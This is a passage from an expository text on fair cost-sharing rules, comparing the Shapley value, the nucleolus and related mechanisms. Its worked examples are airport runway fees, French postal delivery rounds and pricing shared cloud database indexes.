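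The proof is also more concrete than Shapley's. His general argument splits a bill into charges and rebates, such as the rebate of 24 that applied only if Ana and Ben both took part. The runway proof splits the bill into the costs of the stretches. Each of these is itself a small runway bill, which the first four conditions divide equally among the users who need that stretch. The proof therefore uses the conditions only for actual runways.

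But a set of axioms can also be weaker in a narrower setting, because there are fewer cases in which a rule could violate them. Márkus and colleagues point out that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies Shapley's axioms on the class of cost functions that never fall when a group grows, but that other rules also satisfy them on the class of those that always rise. Uniqueness therefore has to be proved separately for each class of problems.

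Moulin and Shenker derived the same fees in 1992 without additivity. Besides equal treatment and full allocation, they required that a user's charge not depend on the cost of stretches that user does not need. If D switched to an aircraft whose runway costs 30, for example, A, B and C would still pay 2, 3 and 4. This requirement is the runway version of Young's marginality and is probably the easiest of these conditions to explain to an airline.

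### The nucleolus

The main alternative to the Shapley value is the nucleolus, which Schmeidler defined in 1969. Under any division of the cost, a group's saving is what it would cost to serve the group alone minus what its members pay. The nucleolus makes the smallest saving as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

The savings of four groups determine the charges for A, B, C and D. The first group is B, C and D. Without A, they would still need a runway costing 18, so sharing with A saves them exactly what A pays. The same is true of the groups that leave out only B or only C. The fourth group, A, B and C, could build its own runway for 13, so it saves 13 minus what its members pay. These four savings always add up to 13, so the smallest cannot exceed 13/4, or 3.25. It reaches 3.25 only if all four are equal, which means that A, B and C each pay 3.25 and D pays the remaining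 8.25.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Smallest saving of any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Nucleolus | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 8.25 | 3.25 |

The nucleolus charges A and C the same, although C needs a runway that costs 5 more. A's charge also depends on C's needs. If C needed a runway costing 11 instead of 13, the total would still be 18 because D needs a runway costing that much, but A would pay 11/4, or 2.75. Under the Shapley value, A would still pay 2.

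This dependence is a practical drawback when users leave at different times. In the building with shared lighting, A closes after 8 hours. Under the Shapley value, A can pay its share when it closes, but under the nucleolus the manager has to know how long C will stay before calculating A's share.

The nucleolus and the Shapley value give very different fees at Birmingham. Littlechild published a formula for the nucleolus of such problems in 1974, and Thomson reproduces it. With the figures above, the formula gives £7.89 for each of the eight types from the Friendship to the Comet, £40.15 for the Britannia 300 and the Coronado, and £103.46 for the Boeing 707. The Viscounts would pay about £21,000 a year more under the nucleolus than under the Shapley value.

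The eight smaller aircraft types account for 13,287 movements. Compared with building their own runway, they would together save £7.89 a year under the nucleolus and about £4,300 under the Shapley value. The nucleolus leaves them so little because it gives a group's total saving the same weight however many movements share it. A variant divides each group's saving by the number of its members, but Young considers it probably inferior on axiomatic grounds.

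The best argument for the nucleolus is that it always lies in the core if the core is not empty. Young finds this persuasive for a regulated monopoly, since a competitor could otherwise take away a group of customers who pay too much. But runway costs are concave, so the Shapley value also lies in the core, and Young calls the Shapley value "a uniquely desirable method" for such costs.

### Revenue, airlines and congestion

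Littlechild and Owen themselves pointed out in 1977 that a model based only on costs ignores the revenue from flights. Brânzei, Iñarra and colleagues (2003) note in *An Algorithm for the Nucleolus of Airport Profit Problems* that revenue helps determine how long the runway should be, and that no airline will accept a fee higher than its revenue.

Suppose a movement by a Boeing 707 at Birmingham was worth £130 to its airline. That would cover the £102 for the last stretch and leave £28 towards the stretches everyone uses, but the airline would refuse a fee of £162. If half of the 22 movements stopped, the fee for each of the other 11 would rise to about £267, and more airlines might leave. Brânzei and colleagues therefore divide profit instead of cost. In their model, each group builds whichever runway would earn it the most, or none if every runway would lose money. Like Ben, airlines would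 then have reason to understate what a flight is worth to them.

The model also treats every movement as independent, although airlines own fleets. Thomson reports that Vásquez-Brage and colleagues studied dividing costs in two stages in 1997, first among airlines and then among each airline's aircraft. Under the extension of the Shapley value they used, airlines gain by merging.

The model's most important omission is congestion, which Littlechild and Thompson left out because they judged it negligible at most airports. In their model, an extra movement adds no cost if the runway is already long enough, and it lowers other users' fees by sharing the cost of the stretches they use. At a crowded airport, however, an extra movement also delays other aircraft. A small aircraft takes up a landing slot like any other, but it pays the lowest fee under the stretch formula.

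The British Airports Authority was moving in the opposite direction at about the same time. In *The New Pricing Policy of the British Airports Authority*, Little and McLeod (1972) expected the authority's minimum landing fee to deter some general aviation, leaving more capacity for larger aircraft.

The formula can account for some effects of heavy traffic. If more landings only wear out the surface faster, and every landing does the same damage, the airport can still divide the cost of each stretch of runway equally among those who use it. Delay is harder to include because it depends on the time of day. An aircraft that lands at dawn does not delay one that lands at noon, even if both need the same length of runway.

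A charge for delay would also have a different purpose, which is to persuade some users to come at another time or not at all. In a chapter of Young's volume, Balinski and Sand propose auctions for this. At some congested American airports, the Federal Aviation Administration limited hourly landings and take-offs, and committees of airlines divided up the slots. Balinski and Sand would have the airlines bid for these slots in repeated rounds, with all markets open at once, because a take-off slot is of little use without a landing slot at the other end.

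## Postal delivery days

In the examples so far, each user has needed particular days or a particular length of runway. A letter with a week to arrive can be delivered on any of that week's delivery days, so whoever divides the cost must also decide which days' costs the letter should share.

The French postal operator, La Poste, had this problem with three classes of mail. Its carriers went out six days a week. Next-day mail needed all six rounds, mail due within three days needed three, and mail due within seven days needed one, on any day. As Munich explains, European law requires La Poste to keep separate accounts for the services it must provide to everyone, so it has to divide the cost of the rounds among the products it delivers on them.

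Most of the cost of delivery does not depend on mail volume. Arcep's *Décision n° 2008-0165* (2008), a ruling by the French postal regulator, treats the trip to the first address, the route and the stops along it as fixed costs. Only the time spent putting mail into boxes varies with volume. We can therefore measure the cost in rounds and treat each class of mail as one user. As with the aircraft at Birmingham, the charges would differ if every letter were a user.

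### Sixty, thirty and ten per cent

La Poste originally charged 80 per cent of the fixed cost to next-day mail, 15 per cent to three-day mail and 5 per cent to seven-day mail. It reasoned that three of the six rounds would be enough without next-day mail, so next-day mail should pay for the other three, which made up half the cost. It divided the remaining half among all three classes in proportion to the number of rounds each would need on its own, which was six for next-day mail, three for three-day mail and one for seven-day mail.

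Arcep told La Poste to change this rule and required that no class or group of classes pay more than its stand-alone cost, which is the core test. But La Poste's rule already passed that test. Many other rules also pass it, because next-day mail can pay for anything from three to six rounds.

Arcep chose among them by considering how a competitor might enter the market. A firm that started with next-day mail would need six rounds at once, and the slower classes would add none. A firm that started with seven-day mail, then added three-day mail and finally next-day mail, would add one, two and three rounds. Arcep thought this second order better reflected how competition was developing, but it would charge seven-day mail for a full round, as if no other class used that round. Arcep therefore gave every class the same percentage discount on its stand-alone cost. The classes would need ten rounds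 if delivered separately but need only six together, so each pays 60 per cent of its stand-alone cost. Next-day, three-day and seven-day mail pay for 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6 rounds respectively, or 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the total.

The Shapley value gives equal weight to all six orders, including the two that Arcep considered.

| Order of counting | Next-day adds | Three-day adds | Seven-day adds |
|---|---|---|---|
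| Next-day, three-day, seven-day | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Next-day, seven-day, three-day | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-day, next-day, seven-day | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Three-day, seven-day, next-day | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Seven-day, next-day, three-day | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Seven-day, three-day, next-day | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **4.33** | **1.33** | **0.33** |

The shares are about 72, 22 and 6 per cent, as Munich also reports. Bohorquez Suarez and Munich (2023) had already applied the Shapley value to delivery speed by treating it as a runway problem in which next-day mail corresponds to the largest aircraft.

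The two rules differ most in how they split the cost of the three rounds that next-day mail shares with three-day mail. Under both rules, next-day mail covers the three rounds that only it needs. Under the Shapley value, next-day and three-day mail each pay 1.33 towards the shared rounds. Under Arcep's rule, next-day mail pays only 0.6 and three-day mail pays 1.8. That difference is hard to justify by how the classes use the rounds. Arcep defended it by arguing that the slower classes should pay close to what a competitor would charge them.

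Regulators also worry that an operator will assign too much of its cost to its public-service obligations and use the resulting state aid to subsidise its competitive business. In *Allocating the common costs of a public service operator*, Lowing, Munich and Techer (2024) treat the obligations as users and show that, under the Shapley value, changing the obligations can change the share of costs assigned to the operator's other activities.

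### Schedule games

Munich calls problems of this kind schedule games. Each period has a cost, and each user has a list of acceptable schedules, which are sets of periods that would meet that user's needs. The cost function is

c(S) = the lowest total cost of a set of periods that contains an acceptable schedule for every member of S

In two special cases, splitting each period's cost equally gives the Shapley value, and the result is in the core. In the first, every user has only one acceptable schedule, as Ana, Ben and Cora did, so the earlier proof for fixed service periods applies.

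In one version of the problem, users care only about how many delivery days they get, not which ones. Suppose six days cost 1.2, 1.9, 2.0, 2.5, 3.1 and 4.1. User A needs any one day, B any four and C all six. The cheapest way to serve any group is to use the cheapest days, as many as its most demanding member needs. Serving A, B and C separately would cost 1.2, 7.6 and 14.8. A's cheapest day is among B's cheapest four, which are among C's six, so the runway formula for the Shapley value applies. It charges A 0.40, B 3.60 and C 10.80. Splitting each day's cost equally among the users served that day gives the same charges if everyone uses the cheapest days first.

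Three-day mail does not quite fit this second case, because a letter posted on Wednesday could arrive late if carriers delivered this mail only on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Munich allows four patterns: Monday, Wednesday and Friday; Monday, Wednesday and Saturday; Monday, Thursday and Saturday; and Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. With the original three classes, this restriction changes no group's cost. But suppose La Poste adds advertising that must go out on Tuesday and Wednesday. Three-day mail can go out on only one of those days, so the two classes together need four rounds. If the accountants assumed that any three days were allowed, they would count only three. Advertising would then pay 0.58 of a round instead of 0.75, and next-day mail would pay 4.08 instead of 3.75.

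### When every pair could do better

Giving users more choice of schedule can leave them with no stable way to divide the cost. In an example from Munich, each of three users can choose between two schedules.

| User | One schedule | The other schedule |
|---|---|---|
| A | Days 1–2, cost 1.9 | Days 3–5, cost 3.0 |
| B | Days 1–2, cost 1.9 | Days 7–8, cost 2.3 |
| C | Days 3–5, cost 3.0 | Days 6–8, cost 2.8 |

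The cheapest way to serve all three is to run the service on days 1–2 and 6–8, which costs 4.7. Under the Shapley value, A pays 1.3, B pays 1.2 and C pays 2.2.

| Group | Cheapest days | Cost | Total of Shapley charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| B | 1–2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| C | 6–8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| A and B | 1–2 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| A and C | 3–5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| B and C | 6–8 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
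| All three | 1–2 and 6–8 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Under this division, no user would pay less alone, but every pair would pay less by leaving. Under any other division, at least one pair would still pay less by leaving. The costs of the three pairs add up to 7.7, and each user belongs to two pairs, so charges that give no pair a reason to leave can total at most half of that, or 3.85. The facility costs 4.7, so the core is empty.

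Any two users can share days, but each pair would share different ones. A adds nothing to the cost of serving B, but adds 1.9 to the cost of serving B and C together, so the cost function is not concave. If B and C left to share days 6–8, A would have to pay 1.9 alone and would offer B a better deal on days 1–2. C would then be alone and could make A a better offer on days 3–5, and so on without end.

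Splitting each day's cost equally doesn't determine a unique set of charges either, because B can use days 1–2 with A or days 7–8 with C without changing the total cost. If B joins A, the charges are 0.95 for A, 0.95 for B and 2.80 for C. If B joins C, they are 1.90 for A, 1.15 for B and 1.65 for C. B's choice changes B's own charge by only 0.20, but changes A's by 0.95 and C's by 1.15.

Other schedule games have the same problem as this example. Munich proves that schedule games can produce every cost function that meets two mild conditions: adding a user never lowers the cost, and serving two separate groups together never costs more than serving them apart. For each group, Munich creates a day that any member can use and that costs the amount the function assigns to the group. For the three towns that needed water, for example, a day costing 10.3 million dollars would suit either of the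 first two towns. Some of these cost functions have an empty core, so no rule can guarantee a stable division for every schedule game.

### Coherent schedules

Munich restores the guarantee by looking for what she calls a coherent schedule, which assigns each user one acceptable set of periods. Under such a schedule, any group could keep its assigned periods and still be served at the lowest possible cost if everyone else left.

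Suppose La Poste delivers seven-day mail on Mondays and three-day mail on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. This schedule is coherent because, if next-day mail disappeared, the other two classes would still need the three rounds they already use. If the classes using each round split its cost equally, all three share Monday, next-day and three-day mail share Wednesday and Friday, and next-day mail pays for the other days. Next-day mail is then charged 4.33 rounds, three-day mail 1.33 and seven-day mail 0.33, the same as under the Shapley value.

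If three-day mail moves to Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays, La Poste still runs six rounds, but the schedule is no longer coherent, because without next-day mail the two slower classes would use four rounds when three would be enough. Splitting each round equally among the classes that use it charges next-day mail 4 rounds (about 67 per cent), three-day mail 1.5 (25 per cent) and the slowest class 0.5 (about 8 per cent). Both slower classes pay more than before because they no longer share a day with each other. These charges are also in the core, but they are not the Shapley value.

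Under a coherent schedule, every group has the same cost as it would if each user's assigned periods were the only acceptable ones, so the problem reduces to the case of fixed service periods. But confirming that a schedule is coherent can require checking every group, and twenty users can form about a million groups. A sign-in sheet records which days people used, but not which days they would have used in a smaller group.

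A core can exist even without a coherent schedule. Suppose C, in the three-user example, can use only days 3–5. The total cost is then 4.9, and in the only division in the core, A pays nothing, B pays 1.9 and C pays 3.0. B and C must each pay for their own days anyway, so either would accept any contribution from A to share them, and their competition drives A's charge to zero. Under the Shapley value, A pays 0.63, B 1.58 and C 2.68. This division is outside the core because A and B together pay about 2.22, more than the 1.9 it would cost them to share days 1–2.

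Munich obtains the core division by charging each user only for the days that user could keep at no extra cost in every possible group. A has no such days and so pays nothing. She acknowledges that this may seem less fair than an equal split, even though it is the only stable division.

### Paying only for indispensable days

Moulin and Laigret (2011), in *Equal-need sharing of a network under connectivity constraints*, proposed a simpler rule for users with several options. It splits the cost of each resource equally among the users who cannot do without it. The rule applies only if every resource is indispensable to at least one user. It then always gives a division in the core, and it is the only symmetric rule that does so and is additive in resource costs.

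The drawback is that flexible users may pay nothing. Next-day mail needs every round, but neither slower class needs any particular one, so next-day mail would be charged for all six. Hougaard and Moulin (2018), in *Sharing the cost of risky projects*, give an example with two projects that cost 1 each. One user needs just one project, which can be either, and the other user needs both. The equal-need rule charges the second user 2. Hougaard and Moulin consider this too harsh, because the flexible user still needs one of the projects. The Shapley value charges the flexible user 0.50 and the other user 1.50.

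They also describe a counting rule from their earlier work, which divides the cost of each item in proportion to the fraction of each user's acceptable sets that include it. For La Poste, any given day is in the only acceptable set for next-day mail, in half of the sets for three-day mail if any three days will do, and in one sixth of the sets for seven-day mail. These fractions are in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, which gives exactly Arcep's 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If three-day mail is limited to the four permitted patterns, the shares are about 61, 29 and 10 per cent. Arcep's percentages therefore have a day-by-day justification as well as the one based on competition.

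Hougaard and Moulin avoid applying the Shapley value to stand-alone costs, partly because the result is not additive in the costs of the items. Suppose wages cost 1 on Monday and 3 on Tuesday, while vehicles cost 3 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday. One user needs either day and another needs both. If the manager divides wages and vehicles separately, the flexible user pays 0.50 towards each under the Shapley value, or 1 in total. If the manager divides the combined bill instead, each day costs 4 and the flexible user pays 2.

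Although the Shapley value is still additive when two cost functions are added, the separate costs of serving the flexible user do not add up to the combined cost, because the separate calculations assume Monday's driver and Tuesday's van. The combined cost is correct, so the discrepancy is more a reason to add up all of a day's costs before dividing them than an objection to the Shapley value. Hougaard and Moulin's other reason is that their users must pay for every item, including any that nobody needs. That requirement suits an existing network, but a postal operator can cancel an unnecessary round.

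### The rule since 2023

In January 2023 La Poste reorganised its letter service around three-day delivery and withdrew the paper next-day letter. It now runs "dense" rounds, on which carriers stop wherever there is mail to deliver, and "non-dense" rounds, on which they stop only for urgent mail and mail that has reached its deadline. Arcep's *Décision n° 2024-0676* (2024) replaced the old percentages, starting with the 2023 accounts. Arcep estimates that if each class were delivered separately, urgent mail, which now includes two-day mail, would need three dense rounds a week, non-urgent mail three, and seven-day mail one. Urgent and non-urgent mail are therefore each allocated 3/7 of the cost of the dense rounds, or about 43 per cent, and seven-day mail 1/7, or about 14 per cent.

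If the three classes can share the same three dense rounds, their Shapley shares of the cost are about 44, 44 and 11 per cent. The two rules give much closer results than before because urgent mail no longer needs more dense rounds than non-urgent mail.

For the non-dense rounds, Arcep divides the cost by volume because it considers that each item causes the same cost and the total varies with the number of items. Under those assumptions, an item's marginal cost is the same whatever order the items are added in, so charging by volume gives the Shapley value.

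## Shared database indexes for users who come and go

La Poste knew which classes of mail it carried before anyone divided the cost of a round. By contrast, a company that hosts a database for many customers may first have to decide whether a shared improvement, such as an index or a materialized view, is worth its cost, and only the customers know what it is worth to them. An index, like the index of a book, lets the database find records without reading a whole table. A materialized view is a table of results that the database computes in advance and stores. Both cost something to build and keep, but they can speed up queries for everyone who uses the same data.

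Upadhyaya, Balazinska and Suciu (2012), in *How to Price Shared Optimizations in the Cloud*, described two ways cloud providers charged for such improvements at the time. Amazon's SimpleDB indexed all data automatically and included the cost in its basic price, so customers paid for indexes whether or not they needed them. Amazon's RDS let a customer order extra copies of a database to speed up reading and charged that customer the full cost, which makes little sense when others would use the copies too. Upadhyaya and his co-authors looked for a rule under which the provider would build an index when enough users valued it and recover the cost from them.

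The Shapley value divides the set-up cost of an index equally among its users. The difficulty is finding out which users would pay such a share without giving any of them a reason to lie.

### The Shapley value mechanism

Moulin and Shenker (1996), in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, analysed a procedure that starts from Shapley charges and lets users drop out. For a single index it works as follows:

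1. Each user bids what access to the index is worth to them.
2. The provider divides the cost equally among the bidders.
3. Anyone whose bid is below this share drops out, and the provider divides the cost among those who remain.
4. The provider repeats the third step until every remaining bid covers the share. The remaining users get access and pay the share. If nobody remains, the provider does not build the index.

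Suppose an index costs 60 and four users bid 40, 32, 18 and 5. The first share is 15, so the user who bid 5 drops out. The share rises to 20, and the user who bid 18 drops out. The other two pay 30 each.

An honest bid is best here, whatever the others bid. Each user in effect faces a price that their own bid cannot change, which is the share the procedure would reach if that user never dropped out. The user who values the index at 40 faces a price of 30, so any bid of 30 or more buys access for 30, and a lower bid forfeits it. The user who values the index at 18 faces a price of 20, so a bid high enough to win access would lose them 2.

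The procedure also works for other concave cost functions, with Shapley charges in place of equal shares. Concavity ensures that a user's charge never falls when someone else drops out, so nobody who has dropped out would want to return in a later round.

Moulin and Shenker proved that the mechanism is also truthful for groups, meaning that no group can benefit some of its members and harm none by misreporting together, as long as they do not pay each other. With side payments, the user who values the index at 32 could pay the user who values it at 18 an amount of 2 to bid 20. Three users would then share the cost at 20 each, and the user who values the index at 32 would save 8 overall.

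### The price of honest bids

In this example, two users go without the index even though it already exists and sharing it with them would add no cost. Total welfare, the value of access to the users who get it minus the cost, is 72 − 60 = 12. If all four had access, it would be 95 − 60 = 35. But if the provider opened the index to everyone after recovering the cost, users would have a reason to bid low and wait.

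Young remarks that no bidding procedure can in general select the right users, recover exactly the cost and elicit truthful bids, and this applies here. Moulin and Shenker credit the result to Green, Kohlberg and Laffont (1976). If we assume that nobody pays more than they bid, the four bids show why these three requirements conflict.

To maximize welfare, the provider must give all four users access, because their bids add up to more than the index's cost of 60. The other three bids add up to 55, so the user who values the index at 40 would get access with any bid above 5. The provider can't charge users more than they bid, so it must charge this user at most 5 for an honest bid of 40. Otherwise, the user would bid lower. The index would still be worth building if any one of the other three users left, so each of them would get access with a bid of almost zero and must pay nothing. The provider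 therefore collects at most 5 towards the cost of 60.

Moulin and Shenker showed that charging these minimum bids is essentially the only truthful way to maximize welfare without paying users or charging anyone more than their bid. However, this rule can leave the provider to cover the whole cost. For example, if all four users valued the index at 60, no single bid would be decisive, so nobody would pay.

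The Shapley value mechanism always recovers the cost, but it can leave a worthwhile index unbuilt. In the worst case, n users value it at just under the full cost, half the cost, a third of it, and so on down to 1/n. For the index that costs 60, four such users would value it at just under 60, 30, 20 and 15. The first share is 15, so the lowest bidder drops out. The share rises to 20, and the next bidder drops out, and so on until nobody remains. The four values add up to almost 125, so the users lose a possible gain of almost 65. In general, the worst loss is

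cost × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

This loss grows slowly but without limit as users are added, and it exceeds the cost itself once there are four. Even so, Moulin and Shenker proved that the Shapley value has the smallest worst-case loss of any cost division usable in such a drop-out procedure, which is an argument for it that does not depend on fairness. Under another division, the provider could ask one user at a time, in a fixed order, to pay the whole 60 and give the others free access. If all four valued the index at just under 60, each would refuse in turn, and they would lose a possible gain of almost 180.

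### Waiting for someone else to pay

The mechanism assumes that everyone bids at the same time, but cloud users arrive and leave when they like. Upadhyaya and colleagues suppose that the provider sets a single cost for building and maintaining the index over a period such as a month. A separate charge for maintenance could leave users with an index that they had paid to build but could not afford to keep. The period is divided into slots, such as hours, days or weeks, and users bid for each slot they want. At the end of the period, the provider recalculates the cost, and everyone who still wants the index must buy it again.

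If the Shapley value mechanism is run in every slot until enough people bid, and the index is then free for later users, a user can gain by waiting. Upadhyaya and colleagues give an example in which the slots are weeks and an index costs 100. User A needs it only in week 1, when it is worth 101 to A. User B could use it in weeks 1 and 2, and it is worth 26 to B in each. If both bid honestly, they pay 50 each in week 1. If B stays away until week 2, A pays for the whole index and B uses it for nothing.

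| B's behaviour | A pays | A's gain | B pays | B's gain | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bids in week 1 | 50 | 51 | 50 | 2 | 53 |
| Hides until week 2 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 26 | 27 |

B gains 24 by hiding, and A loses 50. The remaining 26 is the value of B's first week, which is lost to everyone.

Similar problems arise whenever a seller repeats a procedure designed for a single sale. *Online Mechanisms* (Parkes, 2007) gives the example of a seller who auctions one ice cream an hour and charges the highest bidder the second-highest bid. Two buyers, who value an ice cream at 100 and 80, are willing to buy in either of two hours. A third values one at 60 but will buy only in the second hour. The buyer who values an ice cream at 100 pays 80 by bidding 100 in the first hour, but only 60 by waiting until the buyer who values one at 80 has bought an ice cream and left.

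### The AddOn mechanism

Upadhyaya and colleagues propose a rule called AddOn. In each slot, the provider takes four steps:

1. For each user who is present but does not yet have access, it adds up the user's bids for this slot and all later ones.
2. It takes the list of everyone who has had access so far. Nobody ever comes off this list, even after leaving.
3. It runs the Shapley value mechanism with the people on the list and the newcomers together. Those on the list cannot drop out. Newcomers whose remaining bids cover the share get access and join the list.
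4. Anyone on the list who leaves at the end of the slot pays the latest share, which is the cost divided by the number of people on the list.

Users can raise their bids for future slots but cannot bid for slots that have passed.

The rule removes B's reason to hide. If B arrives in week 2, A is already on the list, so B's share would be 50. B's remaining value is only 26, so B gets no access. Upadhyaya works through this case in the doctoral thesis *Managing Premium Data* (2015) and finds that B gains nothing by hiding, compared with 2 by bidding honestly.

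A longer example shows how the shares change. The index again costs 100. A needs it in week 1, when it is worth 101 to A. B could use it for three weeks, and it is worth 16 a week to B. C and D need it only in week 2, when it is worth 26 to each of them.

| Week | Remaining bids of users without access | Share | List after this week's bids | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 101, B 48 | 100 | A | A pays 100 |
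| 2 | B 32, C 26, D 26 | 25 | A, B, C, D | C and D pay 25 each |
| 3 | None | 25 | A, B, C, D | B pays 25 |

In week 1, sharing the index would cost A and B 50 each. This exceeds B's value of 48, so B drops out and A pays the full cost. In week 2, B's remaining value is only 32, but the cost is now split four ways, so B, C and D each get access for 25.

The provider collects 175 for an index that cost 100. Payments under AddOn always cover the cost. The final shares of everyone on the list add up to exactly the cost, and people who left earlier paid at least the final share, because the list only grows and the share only falls.

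The Shapley value would charge each of the four users 25. A pays 100 instead because A left before the others arrived and AddOn gives no refunds. Ana and Ben were in the same position when they paid 15 each to install a machine that Cora would also use, except that here the provider keeps the extra 75. In his thesis, Upadhyaya says the main motive for this work was scientific collaboration, in which a non-profit organisation hosts shared data and needs to recover its costs through fair charges. Such an organisation would find it hard to justify keeping the extra money from A.

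### Bidding without knowing who comes next

Upadhyaya and colleagues call AddOn truthful, but in a weaker sense than the Shapley value mechanism is. They assume that users know nothing about later arrivals and judge each possible bid by its worst possible outcome. A rule is truthful in this sense if no other bid has a better worst outcome than an honest one.

The worst case for a user under AddOn is that nobody else arrives, because newcomers can only lower the user's cost share or help the user get access sooner. The user's outcome then depends on a single run of the Shapley value mechanism, in which a user does best by bidding honestly.

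Parkes, in a chapter of the book that Upadhyaya and colleagues cite for their framework, uses "truthful" for a stronger condition, which requires honest reporting to be best whatever the other users report, including those who arrive later. AddOn fails this condition, as the longer example shows. Suppose B claims a value of 17 a week instead of 16. B's total claim is now 51, enough to share the index with A at 50 each. B gets access in all three weeks, which is worth 48, and pays only 25 on leaving because C and D have joined by then. B gains 23 instead of 7. A also benefits, paying 50 instead of 100.

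B's risk is that C and D never come, leaving B to pay 50 for something worth 48. A user who considers only the worst case would not risk this loss of 2, but one who expects others to come might. If B thinks that C and D will both come with probability q, and that otherwise nobody will, the exaggerated bid gains 23q − 2(1 − q) on average and the honest one gains 7q. Exaggerating is therefore better on average whenever q is more than one ninth. Scientists in the same department would often know enough about each other's plans to judge whether q is that high.

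A user can also gain by leaving later than necessary. If A had kept the account open until week 2, with a bid of zero for that week, A would have paid 25 instead of 100. Staying costs A nothing even if nobody else arrives, so A has no reason to leave early. The worst-case definition does not count staying as a profitable lie because it makes no difference in the worst case. If everyone stayed until the end of the period, they would all pay the final share, and the provider would collect exactly the cost. In the longer example, each user would pay 25, the Shapley value.

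The provider could get the same result by refunding A. The argument for worst-case truthfulness would still hold, because A gets no refund if nobody else arrives. The next section discusses rules that let earlier users' shares fall as others join.

AddOn does better against hiding, which it was designed to prevent. A user with a single account who bids too low or arrives late can only delay their own access and keep other people off the list, which raises the share each user pays. Hiding therefore never helps such a user, whatever later users do. Users still have an incentive to exaggerate and to stay too long, but both tend to bring more people onto the list or lower what they pay. The user who exaggerates bears the risk, and the provider still recovers its cost.

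### False identities

When users divide a known bill, opening a second account only raises a user's charge. But it can be profitable when users bid for access, because it can keep others from dropping out.

In an example from Upadhyaya and colleagues, an index costs 101. It is worth 101 to Alice and 1 to each of 99 other users, and everyone needs it in the same time slot. Split among 100 users, the cost is 1.01 each, which is more than the index is worth to the other 99. They drop out, and Alice pays the full 101, so she gains nothing. If she opens a second account, the cost is split among 101 bidders and each share falls to 1, so everyone stays. Alice then pays 2 for her two accounts and gains 99.

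Nobody else is worse off, because the other users pay what the index is worth to them and the provider still collects 101. Upadhyaya and colleagues prove this in general for a single index. If Alice gains from having several accounts, they cost her less in total than her one account did, so the charge per account must have fallen, and everyone who would have had access anyway still has it at a lower price.

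The paper does not try to prevent Alice from using a second account, because the provider could not distinguish this from ordinary cooperation. Alice could also ask her friend Bob to bid and then reimburse him. Through her second account, she in effect pays the small subsidy that keeps the other 99 users in, which a truthful rule cannot require her to pay.

But if everyone would have stayed in anyway, a false identity only adds to its owner's total charge, as it does with a known bill. Alice does not take this risk, because if the others dropped out anyway, she would pay 101 in total with either one account or two.

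### Interchangeable indexes

So far, the value of each index to users has been independent of the others, so the provider can run the mechanism separately for each one and add up the charges. But two indexes may speed up the same query, and a user who has one may not want the other. Upadhyaya and colleagues consider users who name a set of acceptable indexes and a single value for access to any one of them.

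Suppose indexes 1, 2 and 3 cost 60, 180 and 100, and four users bid for a single slot.

| User | Acceptable indexes | Bid |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 or 2 | 100 |
| B | 3 | 101 |
| C | 1, 2 or 3 | 60 |
| D | 2 | 70 |

The provider first runs the Shapley value mechanism for each index as if it were the only one. Index 1 would cost A and C 30 each, index 2 would cost A, C and D 60 each, and index 3 would cost B and C 50 each. The provider builds index 1, which has the lowest share, and gives A and C access to it. It then repeats the procedure with the remaining users and indexes. B is now the only bidder for index 3 and pays 100. D is the only bidder for index 2, which costs far more than D's bid, so D gets nothing.

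As with flexible mail, one user's choice affects what others pay. If C had used index 3, B would have paid 50 instead of 100. But C has no reason to help. If C left index 1 out of the bid, C would share index 3 with B and pay 50 instead of 30. (Upadhyaya and colleagues put the charge at 60, but they overlook that index 3 would then have the lowest share.)

When users come and go, the provider repeats this procedure in each slot with users' remaining bids, as in AddOn. Upadhyaya and colleagues call this version SubstOn. Users who have access to an index cannot switch to another. Suppose index 1 costs 60 and index 3 costs 50. A and B share index 1 at 30 each, and A leaves. C then arrives and can use only index 3. B would also accept index 3 and could share it with C at 25 each, but must stay with index 1 and pay 30.

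This restriction prevents a new kind of lie. Suppose D arrives with C and would accept either index. If D says so, D joins index 1, where the share falls to 20. If B could switch, D might attract B to index 3 by claiming to need it, and B, C and D would then pay about 16.70 each. Since B cannot switch, D would have to share index 3 with C alone and pay 25, which is more than the 20 D would pay by telling the truth.

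False identities are more harmful when indexes are interchangeable. In another example, index 1 costs 6 and index 2 costs 5. A bids 5 for index 1, B bids 2.51 for either, and C bids 7 for index 2. With honest bids, B and C share index 2 at 2.50 each and A gets nothing. If A opens two accounts that bid 2.50 each, B joins them on index 1, where each account pays only 2. A pays 4 in total and gains 1. C has to pay the full 5 for index 2, which is 2.50 more than before.

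To plan this, A needs to know how many others are bidding and how much. Upadhyaya and colleagues argue that users will rarely have this information and that a wrong guess could cost them money. Their proofs of truthfulness for interchangeable indexes assume that users do not know each other's values. That assumption is plausible for strangers on a public cloud, but less so for a small research group.

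### Comparison with a regret-based method

Upadhyaya and colleagues compared their rules with a method that Dash, Kantere and others had developed for cloud databases. That method adds up the value that users would have gained so far if an index had existed from the start, a total called regret. When regret reaches the cost of the index, the provider builds the index and tries to recover the cost from later users.

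The regret-based method relies on users to report honestly. A user who needs to run one expensive query can first submit many cheap queries on the same data, claiming to want fast results but refusing to pay for them. Regret builds up until the provider creates the index, and the user then runs the expensive query for a small part of the cost. The method also doesn't guarantee that enough users will come later to pay for the index.

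The simulations gave the regret-based method an advantage by letting the provider set its price with perfect knowledge of what later users would pay, and by leaving out manipulation. In the basic set-up, each of 6 or 24 users needed an index in one randomly chosen slot out of 12. Upadhyaya and colleagues varied the cost of the index and measured total welfare.

With six users and a single index, AddOn produced on average 1.43 times as much welfare as the regret-based method, over the range of costs where that method produced positive welfare. With 24 users, the regret-based method did better at some higher costs, because AddOn builds an index only when current bids cover its cost. But the regret-based method soon began to lose money as costs rose. Over costs from 0 to 3, average welfare was 0.87 under AddOn and −0.63 under the regret-based method.

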